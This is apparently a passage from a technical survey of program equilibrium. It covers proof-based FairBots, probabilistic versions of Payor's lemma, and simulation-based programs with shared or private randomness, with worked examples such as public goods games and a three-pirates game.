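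Demski's main complaint about Löbian cooperation is that it can fail because one participant reasons in PA and another in PA+1, even if both are almost certain that the two systems are sound. Barasz and colleagues showed that simple FairBots tolerate such differences. The complaint applies more to programs that compare the provable consequences of several actions. Demski considers Payor's lemma a more promising starting point for programs that reason with probabilities, but hadn't found a general decision procedure based on it.

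### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Barasz and colleagues describe a finite FairBot that checks every proof up to length N and cooperates if one of them shows that the other player cooperates. A bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that two such programs cooperate if N is large enough. Critch analyzed cooperation under such limits in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

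The proof has to describe searches through all proofs of length up to N, yet be shorter than N. This is possible because it only has to mention the number N, not carry out the searches, and a limit of a trillion takes only six more digits to write than a limit of a million. Raising N therefore raises the limit by far more than it lengthens the proof.

For a group to cooperate, every member's search limit must be high enough to reach the shortest proof that everyone contributes. If even one program has too little computing power to find that proof, it keeps its unit, as an unconditional defector would. The statement that everyone contributes is then false, so the other programs won't find a proof of it however long they search.

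Larger groups also need longer proofs, because a proof that everyone contributes has to cover each member's program, but how much longer depends on the design. In Critch's theorem, the members all check the same statement about the group, so one application of the lemma is enough. Critch notes that programs with individual tests can also cooperate, but that their proof is more nested, as A reasons about B's reasoning about C. Payor's proof for individual tests removes one member at a time. It assumes that C provably contributes, shows that A and B then cooperate as a pair, and uses this result to satisfy C's test.

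Exhaustive proof search takes exponential time, as cousin_it (2026) points out in *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, so even a modest increase in proof length makes it much slower. Suppose each extra member adds 100 symbols to the shortest proof, and the alphabet has only two symbols. Each new member then multiplies the number of texts to check by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A proof's existence is therefore little help to a real group if its programs have to find the proof by trying every text.

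As an alternative, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it) proposes that two programs construct the required proofs directly, which takes only polynomial time. Each program builds a proof that the other cooperates, checks the proof, and cooperates if it is valid.

In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander objects to the rule that a program defects when its proof search fails, because the rule forces the programmer to choose a maximum proof size. Alternatively, the program can search for a proof that favours cooperating and a proof that favours defecting at the same time, and act on whichever it finds first.

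*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (December 2026), by the same writer, constructs a two-player program of this kind. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against an unconditional defector. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so an ordinary FairBot would cooperate with anyone, while the new program's action would depend on the order of its search. However, the new program runs forever if it finds neither proof.

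### Probability instead of proof

People and most computer systems are rarely certain of what others will do, so a probabilistic test would be more useful than one that requires proof. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) replaces "x is provable" with "x has probability above c", for a fixed threshold c between 0 and 1.

This change breaks the usual proof of Löb's theorem because distributivity no longer holds. If c is 0.9, "x implies y" and x can each have a probability just above 0.9 while y has a probability just above 0.8. Each further inference of this kind can lower the probability again.

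The proof of Payor's lemma uses distributivity only in line 2, where the implication x → (□x → x) is certain. If x certainly implies y, then y is at least as probable as x, so if x's probability exceeds c, y's does too. Necessitation also still holds, since a provable statement has probability 1, which is above c. The remaining lines stay the same. For Demski's version, suppose it is provable that x holds whenever the statement "if x has probability above c, then x is true" itself has probability above c. Then x is provable.

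Demski labelled the result "too good to be true?" and wasn't sure that its axioms were reasonable. The axioms are trivially consistent, because assigning probability 1 to every statement satisfies them. It is harder to tell whether they remain consistent when combined with the ordinary laws of probability, because the language can describe its own probabilities. It therefore contains sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 1/2", which can create paradoxes.

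Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to remove this doubt by using an existing logic that Christiano and others had shown to be consistent. Kumar also gave each member of the group its own threshold, so evidence that everyone will cooperate satisfies them all only if it pushes the probability above the highest threshold. If three members require probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the probability must exceed 0.9.

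Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions. A commenter pointed out that Kumar's argument assumes a statement has probability 1 only if it is provable. In Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" has probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar's argument therefore doesn't settle Demski's question about consistency.

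Another comment on Kumar's post considers unreliable members, who cooperate with some probability when their test succeeds. If each of three members cooperates with a probability above 2/3, the probability that all three cooperate is above zero, however their failures are related. At 0.9 each, it is at least 0.7. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, because each extra member adds a possible failure. At 0.9 each, nine members are guaranteed a probability of only 0.1, and ten have no guarantee. The result is also weaker than Critch's theorem because it concerns the probability that the programs assign to cooperation and doesn't prove that they cooperate.

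### Agreements in other games

Critch's programs require specifying in advance which action counts as cooperation. Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends provability-based programs to any game with finitely many players and actions. Each program chooses an action based on what is provable about the other players. Its choice can also depend on what those players would do if a simpler program replaced it. To prevent circular definitions, each program has a rank, and its hypothetical replacements must have a lower rank.

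If these programs can only output definite actions, some games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Mennen shows that for any finite set of programs, the opponent can write a program that beats them all, so choosing a program at random doesn't help. Mennen therefore also allows programs to output random strategies, such as heads with probability 1/2. Every game then has an equilibrium in which the programs ignore one another and play an equilibrium of the original game.

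Mennen's next theorem shows how a group can improve on such an equilibrium when other strategies would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Each player submits a program with two parts.

1. If it is provable that all the other players use their parts of the better strategies, use your own part.
2. Otherwise, revert to the original equilibrium.

By Löb's theorem, the programs all find the proof and use the better strategies. If one player's program behaves differently, the proof no longer exists and the others revert to their original equilibrium strategies. The deviator can then get at most its original payoff, which is no more than it gets under the agreement.

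Reverting is more complicated if the original programs also relied on proofs, because each program now faces opponents with an extra rule. Mennen handles this by making the programs reason as if the failed agreement had never existed.

In the public goods game, the original equilibrium is that nobody contributes. If the better strategies are for everyone to contribute fully, Mennen's construction produces the group FairBot. Its advantage over Tennenholtz's program, for groups in general, is that the response doesn't depend on who deviated. The programs don't have to identify the deviator or agree on a separate punishment for each player, and the punishers don't need a shared coin. But the construction supports only agreements that give every player at least their payoff in some equilibrium. Tennenholtz's program can support more agreements, because minimax values may be lower than equilibrium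 payoffs.

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium that no other deterministic choice of programs could improve on for everyone. Players might do better by choosing their programs at random. Mennen proves that random choice lets them imitate any lottery over joint actions, even without shared random numbers. Player 1 draws a joint action from the lottery and submits a program that encodes it in how the program would behave under an irrelevant hypothetical condition. The other programs work out this behaviour and take the actions it specifies.

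Such a lottery may not be an equilibrium, because player 1 controls the draw. In the three-player threshold game, a fair draw of who sits out would give player 1 an average of 7/3, but player 1 could get 3 by always submitting the program in which player 1 sits out.

Mennen also studies a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gains so much that both players would rather flip a fair coin to decide which of them defects than both cooperate. An equilibrium gives the same payoffs as this coin flip, but only if the players can choose among programs of unlimited rank. With any fixed limit on rank, every equilibrium could be improved on for both players. Mennen leaves open whether every game has an equilibrium that cannot be improved on in this way when rank is unlimited, but considers it plausible.

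## Groups that cooperate by simulating one another

A proof-based program must be able to reason about its opponents' code. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is much easier. A natural program for the two-player prisoner's dilemma therefore runs the other player's program and copies its action. But two copies of this program playing each other never finish, because each run starts another.

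Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended the loop with a small change. The resulting grounded simulation program has two steps.

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and copy its action.

When two copies meet, each run stops at step 1 with probability ε, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The last run in the chain cooperates, the run that simulated it copies this action, and so on back to the real programs, so both players always cooperate.

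Suppose two players submit this program in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, and one of them switches to a program that always keeps its unit. That player gains 0.25 by keeping the unit, but loses 0.75 whenever the other program keeps its own, which now happens with probability 1 − ε. The switch therefore raises the player's expected payoff only if ε exceeds 2/3. An extra space in either program makes no difference, since only the programs' behaviour matters.

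Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Any other strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can be turned into a program in the same way. Its first move becomes step 1, its response becomes step 2, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy. This doesn't work for a strategy that also depends on the player's own last move.

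The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld agreed that this was wasteful and suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern and draws the chain's length at random instead of running each simulation.

Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators that it could exploit. Oesterheld told Filan that this is not obviously a mistake. A player might pick a program at random from a list that begins with an unconditional cooperator, where each later program cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the one before it. An opponent that exploited the first program would face defection from the second.

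### Why a third player breaks the program

With three players, the obvious extension runs both other programs and contributes only if both do. Each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of runs grows by a factor of 2(1 − ε) at every level, or 1.98 if ε is 0.01.

Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely the process is to stop. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. A program runs no simulations with probability ε, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, either the program acts at once or both of its simulations finish within t − 1 levels:

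f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) × f(t − 1)²

Suppose f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε). Then

f(t) ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

Since f(0) is also below ε/(1 − ε), f(t) never exceeds this bound. For any ε below 1/2, the programs may therefore run forever. If ε is 0.01, they halt with probability about 1%.

Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that the programs may fail to halt whenever each starts more than one simulation on average. A group of n players that simulate everyone else therefore needs an ε of at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which means the programs often cooperate even with a defector. With three players, a multiplier of 2 and an ε of 0.6, a lone defector still does worse than it would by cooperating, getting 1.8 on average instead of 2. But with nine players and the same multiplier, ε must be at least 7/8, so each of the other eight programs responds to a defector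 with a probability of at most 1/8. The defector gains 7/9 by keeping its unit and loses at most 2/9 on average from the others' responses.

### Copying one player at random

If each program starts at most one simulation, the chain of simulations can't branch, and in some games one simulation is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator provides 1 to every player, including itself, while each defector keeps 2 for itself. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. Each player submits a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise picks one of the other two players at random, runs that player's program and copies its action.

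Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that player 2 defects. By symmetry, player 3 also defects with probability p. Player 2's program runs each of the other two programs with probability (1 − ε)/2, so

p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p, which gives p = q × (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If ε is 0.01, p is about 98% of q. Player 2's program runs player 1's directly less than half the time, but p is still close to q because player 2's program also copies the defection through player 3's. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player who defects, so the switch changes player 1's payoff by q − 2p on average. If ε is at most 1/3, this change is never positive, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium.

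The same calculation works for the public goods game with a multiplier of 2. Three players can sustain full contribution if ε is at most 3/5, and nine players if ε is at most 9/65, or about 0.14. The limit is stricter for nine players because a defection usually has to pass through more programs to reach everyone, and any of them may contribute unconditionally instead of passing it on. Players can also simulate one another in a ring, with player 1 running player 2's program, player 2 running player 3's and player 3 running player 1's.

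In these games nobody has to find out who defected first, because the only punishment is to defect.

### When it matters who defected first

Random copying fails in the three-player game with fines described earlier. Player 2 or 3 gains 5 by defecting. Deterring either of them takes both a fine of 3 from player 1 and a loss of 3 when the other of the two stops cooperating.

Suppose each program runs at most one other program, and players 2 and 3 copy each other. If player 2 starts to defect, player 3 defects in response. When player 1's program then runs player 3's and finds a defection, it can't determine whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2.

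No choice of probabilities solves the problem. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program with probability a and player 3's with probability b, and fines whichever player it finds defecting. Assume also that players 2 and 3 always copy each other, which makes deterrence as strong as possible. If player 2 defects, player 1 fines player 2 with probability a. With probability b, player 1 instead fines player 3 and gives the money to player 2. Player 2 gains 5 from defecting and loses 3 through player 3's response, so the fines must cost player 2 at least 2 on average. This requires 3(a − b) ≥ 2. Deterring player 3 requires 3(b − a) ≥ 2, and the two conditions can't both hold. Cooper and colleagues show that fining the player who was not caught defecting fails for a similar reason.

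### A shared sequence of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with shared randomness. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and use it to coordinate when the simulations stop.

```
1. T := how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
2. For t = 1 to T, and for every player j:
      A(t, j) := the action of j's program when it receives
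                 the shared sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
3. Choose an action based on the record A
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence starts with 0.62, 0.35, 0.87 and 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3 and each program simulates three rounds before it acts.

| Round | Sequence the programs receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.04, … | Act without simulating |
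| 2 (simulated) | 0.87, 0.04, … | Simulate round 1, then act |
| 3 (simulated) | 0.35, 0.87, 0.04, … | Simulate rounds 1 and 2, then act |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.87, 0.04, … | Simulate rounds 1 to 3, then act |

Cooper and colleagues call a program's position in this order its time step. A program runs all the programs, including its own, at every earlier time step, which gives it a record of who defected first. If player 2 defects in round 2 and player 3 responds in round 3, player 1's program finds both defections in the record, in order, and can fine player 2.

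A simulated program's input doesn't show how many numbers are missing from the front of the sequence, so the program can't cooperate in simulations and defect only in the real game. Players of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round are in the same position, because they don't know which round will be the last.

### Halting and running time

Removing numbers from the front of the sequence moves the first number less than ε closer to the front, so every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it. When T reaches 0, a program acts without simulating, so the simulations are at most T levels deep, and T is finite with probability 1. If the players choose different values of ε, the same argument works with T defined by the smallest ε.

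The programs also halt if one player submits a different kind of program, as long as it meets some mild conditions. It must not run itself, must start only finitely many simulations, and must halt if those simulations halt. It may remove numbers from the sequence before passing it on, but never more than some fixed number c. It could therefore remove a single number below ε and prevent the others from stopping there, but the sequence eventually contains c + 1 such numbers in a row, and the program can't remove them all.

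Programs that halt with probability 1 can still take far too long to run. With three players, a program with T earlier rounds sets off 4ᵀ runs, counting its own, which is more than a trillion when T is 20. Each additional round multiplies the number of runs by four but is only slightly less likely than the one before, so the expected running time is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

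Almost all of these runs are duplicates, however, because a program with the same inputs, including the random numbers, always produces the same output. There are only three different runs per round. If the programs store each result and reuse it, 20 earlier rounds take 60 runs instead of a trillion. The expected running time is then finite and polynomial in 1/ε, provided choosing an action from the record takes polynomial time. With three players and an ε of 0.01, the average is 297 simulations. Storing results wouldn't help the branching program described earlier, because each of its runs draws new random numbers.

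### Screening off private randomness

Programs may also need to randomise independently of one another, for example to carry out a punishment, so Cooper and colleagues give each program a second, private sequence of random numbers. But if player 2's program uses a private number to decide whether to contribute, player 1's simulation may show a contribution where player 3's simulation shows none. The two players would then disagree about whether to punish player 2. The simulations would also make different players' choices look correlated, because player 1 has only one private sequence to give to all the programs it runs, while the real programs use separate ones.

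The programs avoid this by screening. If a simulated program reads a private number for any purpose other than passing it on to further simulations, the record shows a special mark in place of the program's action. Ideally, the mark would appear only if the private numbers affected the action, but no algorithm can determine this for every program.

With screening, all the players' programs compile the same record. They can treat a mark as a deviation, and so punish a player who randomises privately when the agreement doesn't allow it. Punishers can still use private numbers, and the rest of the record remains readable.

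### The folk theorem

The simulated rounds and the real one have the same probability distribution as the rounds of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Only the last round, the real one, determines the players' payoffs. Round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, so a player's expected payoff is ε times their expected total payoff in the repeated game.

This also holds if one player submits some other program, as long as all the programs halt. That program's behavior at each time step amounts to a strategy for the repeated game, so if switching to the program were profitable, switching to that strategy would be too. Any equilibrium of the repeated game that the programs can imitate is therefore a program equilibrium.

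To construct such an equilibrium, the group agrees on a sequence of joint actions that gives the intended payoffs on average, and roughly the same payoffs from any later round onwards. If a player is the first to depart from the sequence, the others hold that player to the minimax value in all later rounds. The deviator can gain in only one round and loses in every later one, so the expected loss outweighs the gain if ε is small enough.

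By this argument, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with shared randomness can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minimax value. Tennenholtz's theorem also includes payoffs equal to the minimax value, but it excludes those that require coordinated randomness. A deviator's program can also read the shared random numbers, so punishers can't use them to surprise it. The minimax value is therefore the one for punishers who randomise independently.

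In the three-player threshold game, for example, the players can take turns sitting out, with player 1 sitting out in round 1, player 2 in round 2, player 3 in round 3, and so on. Nobody knows in advance which round will be real. If ε is 0.01, the three players sit out with probabilities of about 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%, and all get close to 7/3 on average. A less regular sequence could make these probabilities exactly equal.

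The game with fines shows how small ε has to be. Suppose players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then always defect, while player 1 fines whoever defected first. If the game reaches the round player 2 has chosen for a first defection, that round is the real one with probability ε, whichever round it is, and player 2 then gains 5. Otherwise, the others' programs find the defection in the record, and player 2 gets at most 5 instead of 6, a loss of at least 1. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if 5ε ≤ 1 − ε, that is, if ε ≤ 1/6.

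The record also helps in games where nobody needs to identify the defector. In the nine-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, all eight other programs respond to a defection in the next round, so full contribution is an equilibrium for any ε up to 9/16, compared with 9/65 if each program copies one other program at random.

### Where the shared numbers come from

The players can produce the shared sequence themselves with a version of the jointly controlled lottery, which no single player can rig. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a randomly drawn string of bits in their program. The programs combine the strings so that each bit of the result depends on the corresponding bit of every string, then use the result to seed a random number generator.

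A seed of limited length can produce only a limited number of sequences, so there is a highest possible time step. A program that could work out it had reached this step would know it was not in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that longer seeds would make this require too much computation and reduce the possible gain from defecting towards zero, but they leave the question to future work. Without shared numbers, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that the folk theorem covers.

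### Devices that coordinate the simulations

An outside device could also coordinate when the simulations stop. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) uses one in games where players hold private information, such as a country's military strength. Players can reveal this information on condition that the others do the same. The device monitors how deeply the simulations are nested and draws one random number for each level. All programs at the same level read the same number, so they stop together. The device hides the level from the programs, because a program that knew its level could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality.

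DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that their programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which a player who deviates can gain at most ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, this limit is about 2% of ū. To make sure they halt, the programs also cut some simulations short and occasionally punish a player who would have cooperated.

Their programs need to simulate each opponent only once, because they can read the exact probabilities with which the opponent would choose its actions. Cooper and colleagues assume that a simulation returns a single action, which is more realistic for a program that nobody can analyse. This is one reason their programs keep a record of many rounds.

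In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device also runs the simulations. It simulates the whole game, and all the players watch the result together before they act. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running a simulation, in which case the players at that level must act without seeing one. Each level contains only one joint simulation, so the process can't branch.

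The simulations need to be nested because players who watched a single simulation would know they were real and nobody would respond to their choice, so in the prisoner's dilemma they would defect. With nested simulations and a 1% chance of refusal, a player about to act has only a 1% chance of being real, however many levels they have just watched. Otherwise, players at a higher level will see what they do. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to a repeated game in which the innermost simulation is the first round, and they derive a folk theorem for any number of players. They knew of no full folk theorem for robust programs in games with more than two players. Cooper and colleagues proved theirs later that year and describe their programs as roughly a decentralised version of the joint simulation device.

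Some of the equilibria are unfair. In one example from Kovarik and colleagues, a prisoner's dilemma player insists on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and threatens to defect permanently if the other player refuses. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if it leaves all of them better off than the ordinary game.

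The device also depends on players being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent could always tell them apart by running a randomly chosen experiment. An agent that succeeded could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. A program that receives only source code and random numbers has less to experiment with than one that can also observe the outside world.

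## Simulation when programs cannot share random numbers

With a shared random sequence or a joint simulation device, all the players' programs work from the same simulated history. If the players have neither, each program receives only a private sequence of random numbers. For this case, Cooper and colleagues change their program only so that it passes its own sequence, shortened from the front, to every program it runs. The programs still halt with probability 1, and storing results still keeps the average running time finite.

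Within one program's simulations, all the players use the same random numbers and respond to one another as they would in a repeated game. But each program draws its own numbers, so each simulates a different repeated game. In Filan's AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes two players who have to act together to punish a third, Alice. One player's program simulates rounds in which Alice defects and both others punish her, so it punishes her in the real game too. The other player's program draws different numbers, sees everyone cooperating, and cooperates. The first player therefore punishes Alice alone, which happened in neither program's simulations.

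### Deviations that longer simulations don't reveal

Cooper and colleagues show how a deviator can get around a long record, even though a program that simulates 99 rounds has 99 chances to catch a player who defects one time in ten. The simulations never remove the first number below ε from the sequence, or anything after it, so the number right after that one is the same in every simulation that a given program starts. If ε is 0.1 and a program's sequence starts with 0.62, 0.35, 0.87, 0.04 and 0.51, that number is 0.51.

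The deviator submits a program that looks up this number and defects if it is below q. Within any one program's simulations, the deviator then defects in every round or in none. Each of the other programs catches the deviator with probability at most q, however many rounds it simulates. Because the programs' sequences are independent, player 2 may catch the deviator when player 3 doesn't, and either may punish when the deviator actually cooperated.

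### Three pirates and their lawyers

Cooper and colleagues show the consequences in a game where three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order (or the only one) get 14 each and the others get nothing.
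- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the other two cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers as soon as a defection appears in the record. A pirate who defects gains 4 if that round is the real one, which has probability ε, and otherwise loses at least 1. Defecting therefore has no expected benefit if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, which simplifies to ε ≤ 1/5.

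Now suppose the random numbers are private and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 by the method above. Each of the other pirates catches this with probability at most 3/4 and otherwise cooperates as agreed.

If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise there are too few lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 14 or 10, depending on whether he really defects, for an average of 13. His expected payoff is therefore 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10¾.

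If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever he defects, because he is first in the order. When he cooperates, he gets 10 if both of the others cooperate, which has probability 1/16, and nothing otherwise. His expected payoff is 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two responses is no better for the punishers than using the more effective one. Pirate 1 therefore gets at least 10 21/32, which is more than the 10 he gets by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

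Each punishment works against some deviations. If pirate 1 rarely defects, the others can deter him by defecting, since he gets nothing when he cooperates and one of them defects. If he almost always defects, both of the others nearly always catch him, and lawyers deter him. But if he defects with probability between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither punishment deters him.

### Which payoffs the programs can sustain

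The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose the players agree on independent strategies, sᵢ for each player i, which give player i a payoff of vᵢ. Player i deviates to some strategy d with probability q. Each other player j then punishes with probability q and otherwise plays sⱼ. Let pⱼ(d) be the average of j's responses to the actions that d produces. If the programs form an equilibrium, every player i's payoff satisfies

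vᵢ ≥ min over punishments p of (max over q and d of uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + qd, (1 − q)sⱼ + q·pⱼ(d) for every j ≠ i)),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff when all players randomise independently. In words, the others must have a plan of punishment under which no deviation pays, whether it is rare or frequent. Cooper and colleagues also prove a near-converse. If every deviation costs player i at least some fixed multiple of q, the programs can sustain the agreement with a small enough ε.

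When q is very small, two players almost never depart from the agreement at the same time, so the test is simpler. The agreement fails if the sum of player i's gain from deviating alone and the changes in i's payoff when each punisher acts alone is positive. The pirates pass this simplified test, since a lone defector gains 4 but loses 10 for each of the others who defects alone. They fail the full test because deviations are more frequent there.

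### Games in which punishers needn't act together

In an additively separable game, each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a player's expected payoff depends on how often each of the others punishes, not on whether they punish at the same time. Cooper and colleagues show that each program chooses its actions with the same probabilities as it would with shared random numbers. In additively separable games, their programs can therefore sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give every player more than their minimax value.

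The linear public goods game belongs to this class. If cᵢ is 1 when player i contributes and 0 otherwise, player i gets

(1 − cᵢ) + (m/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Take three players and a multiplier of 2, and suppose their programs contribute until the record shows a defection and then keep their units. A player who keeps the unit with probability q gains q/3 on average. Each of the other programs simulates at least one round with probability 1 − ε, and the last simulated round shows the defection with probability q. Each of the other two players therefore withholds a contribution with probability at least q(1 − ε), which costs the deviator 2/3 each time. The deviator's net gain is at most

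q/3 − 2 × (2/3) × q(1 − ε),

which is zero or less if ε ≤ 3/4.

For n players and a multiplier of m, the same calculation gives ε ≤ n(m − 1)/(m(n − 1)). With nine players and a multiplier of 2, the limit on ε is 9/16, the same as with shared random numbers. At this multiplier, the limit falls towards 1/2 as the group grows but never below it, so even very large groups can sustain full contribution. The game with fines is also additively separable, and its limit stays at 1/6.

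In threshold public goods games, by contrast, payoffs cannot be written as a sum of separate terms. For example, in the three-player game where two contributions provide the good, player 1's contribution is worth 2 to player 2 if exactly one of players 2 and 3 contributes, and nothing otherwise.

If all three contribute, a player who alone withholds their contribution gets 3 instead of 2, and the others lose nothing. Punishment hurts only if at least two players withhold at once, so a player gains by withholding rarely. If player 1 withholds with probability 0.1 and each of the others responds by withholding with the same probability, player 1 gets about 2.04 on average.

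If the programs shared random numbers, the other two players would withdraw together, and the programs could sustain full contribution. Without shared random numbers, the group can still agree that two particular players contribute, but it can't choose at random who doesn't.

### Why other simulating programs also fail

Some programs do better by simulating more cleverly. In one of Cooper and colleagues' two-player examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4, which leaves player 2 with $2. Against the private-randomness program, player 2 can keep all $6 with probability 1/4, and so average $3 when player 1 sends. Player 1 then keeps the original $3 at most a quarter of the time, so player 2 gets at least 3/4 × $3 = $2.25 on average, more than the $2 from always returning $4.

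Player 1 can prevent this with a program that runs player 2's program twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4. Being greedy with probability 1/4 now earns player 2 an average of only 9/16 × $3, or about $1.69. Player 2's best reply is a program that always returns $4, since any chance of greed lowers the average. That program doesn't run any other program, so the two simulations start no further simulations.

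No such improvement can restore full cooperation among the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove this for all "simulationist" programs, which use the other programs' code only by running it. A simulationist program may run the others against the submitted programs or against further simulationist programs, but not against a program that compares texts, because that could indirectly reveal their text. For example, if player 2's program copies what its opponent does, player 1's program could run it against a text-comparing program and learn about player 2's text from the result. The theorem also does not cover programs that punish by never stopping.

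The proof uses a program's depth, which is the number of nested levels of simulation it sets off and depends on its random numbers. A deviator can work out the depth of the program it was supposed to submit, and defect only if that depth is at least t. Another program can detect this defection only if its own depth is at least t + 1, because every program it runs has a smaller depth.

Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from depth t onwards.

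1. Defecting in response doesn't deter pirate 1, who still gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10½. The others must therefore hire lawyers.
2. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability exactly 3/4 and pirate 3 always notices. If pirate 2 notices with probability x, pirate 1 gets 9x + 13(1 − x), which is at most 10 only if x is at least 3/4. If pirate 1 defects more often, x must be higher still.
3. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect from depth t + 1 onwards. Pirate 2 also gets 14 whenever he defects without two lawyers against him, so the same calculation applies to him.
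4. To deter pirate 2, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t.

Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if each program learns the exact strategies that the others use at every smaller depth. The difficulty is that each program's depth is random and independent of the others'.

Programs that compare texts don't have this problem, since the other two pirates' programs both detect any change and hire lawyers. Proof-based programs don't have it either. Under Mennen's construction, each pirate's program would cooperate if it could prove that the other two cooperate, and otherwise hire a lawyer. All three pirates hiring lawyers is an equilibrium of the original game and gives each of them 9, which is less than they get from full cooperation. A program that defects with probability 3/4 doesn't provably cooperate,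 so both of the others hire lawyers.

### What remains open

Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can sustain. They sketch a program that takes several samples of the shallower rounds and lets each player have a different distribution of depths. They conjecture which payoffs it could sustain, but they have no proof and don't know how far those payoffs fall short of the limits set by their theorem.

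One example shows why the distributions may need to differ. A government is tempted to become a dictatorship, and 99 citizens are tempted to evade taxes. The government suffers for becoming a dictatorship only if all 99 citizens evade taxes at once, so each citizen must be very likely to notice the change. A citizen who rarely evades taxes is seldom caught, and the main deterrent is the small harm of living under a dictatorship. The government must therefore respond about ten times as often as the citizen evades. These two requirements conflict if every program stops with a fixed probability at each level. Other distributions satisfy both, but nobody has shown that programs using them would form an equilibrium.

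For two players, the theorem doesn't rule out efficient outcomes that give both more than their minimax values, subject to a technical condition on small deviations. It is also unknown whether simulationist programs can sustain all of these outcomes. Oesterheld told AXRP in February 2026 that the general case had still not been fully characterised.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Game Theory with Simulation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulator who can't predict the outcomes of the other player's random choices. It finds that simulation then no longer benefits both players in every trust game, though it can still help if the simulator can choose how much to trust. Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on proof-based programs for two players, partly because naive mutual simulation can run forever.

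Players can avoid the problem by producing a shared sequence themselves, but they must all use the same method. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of random numbers and no obvious way to choose among them. In a note added to the transcript, Oesterheld explained that if two players pick different sources, their programs still halt, but the situation is the same as if all random numbers were private.

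## Programs that contribute only if enough others do

A single unconditional defector can stop a group of FairBots from contributing, even if the FairBots would gain by contributing without that player. A quorum program has a weaker condition. It contributes only if at least a set number of players contribute or are committed to contributing.

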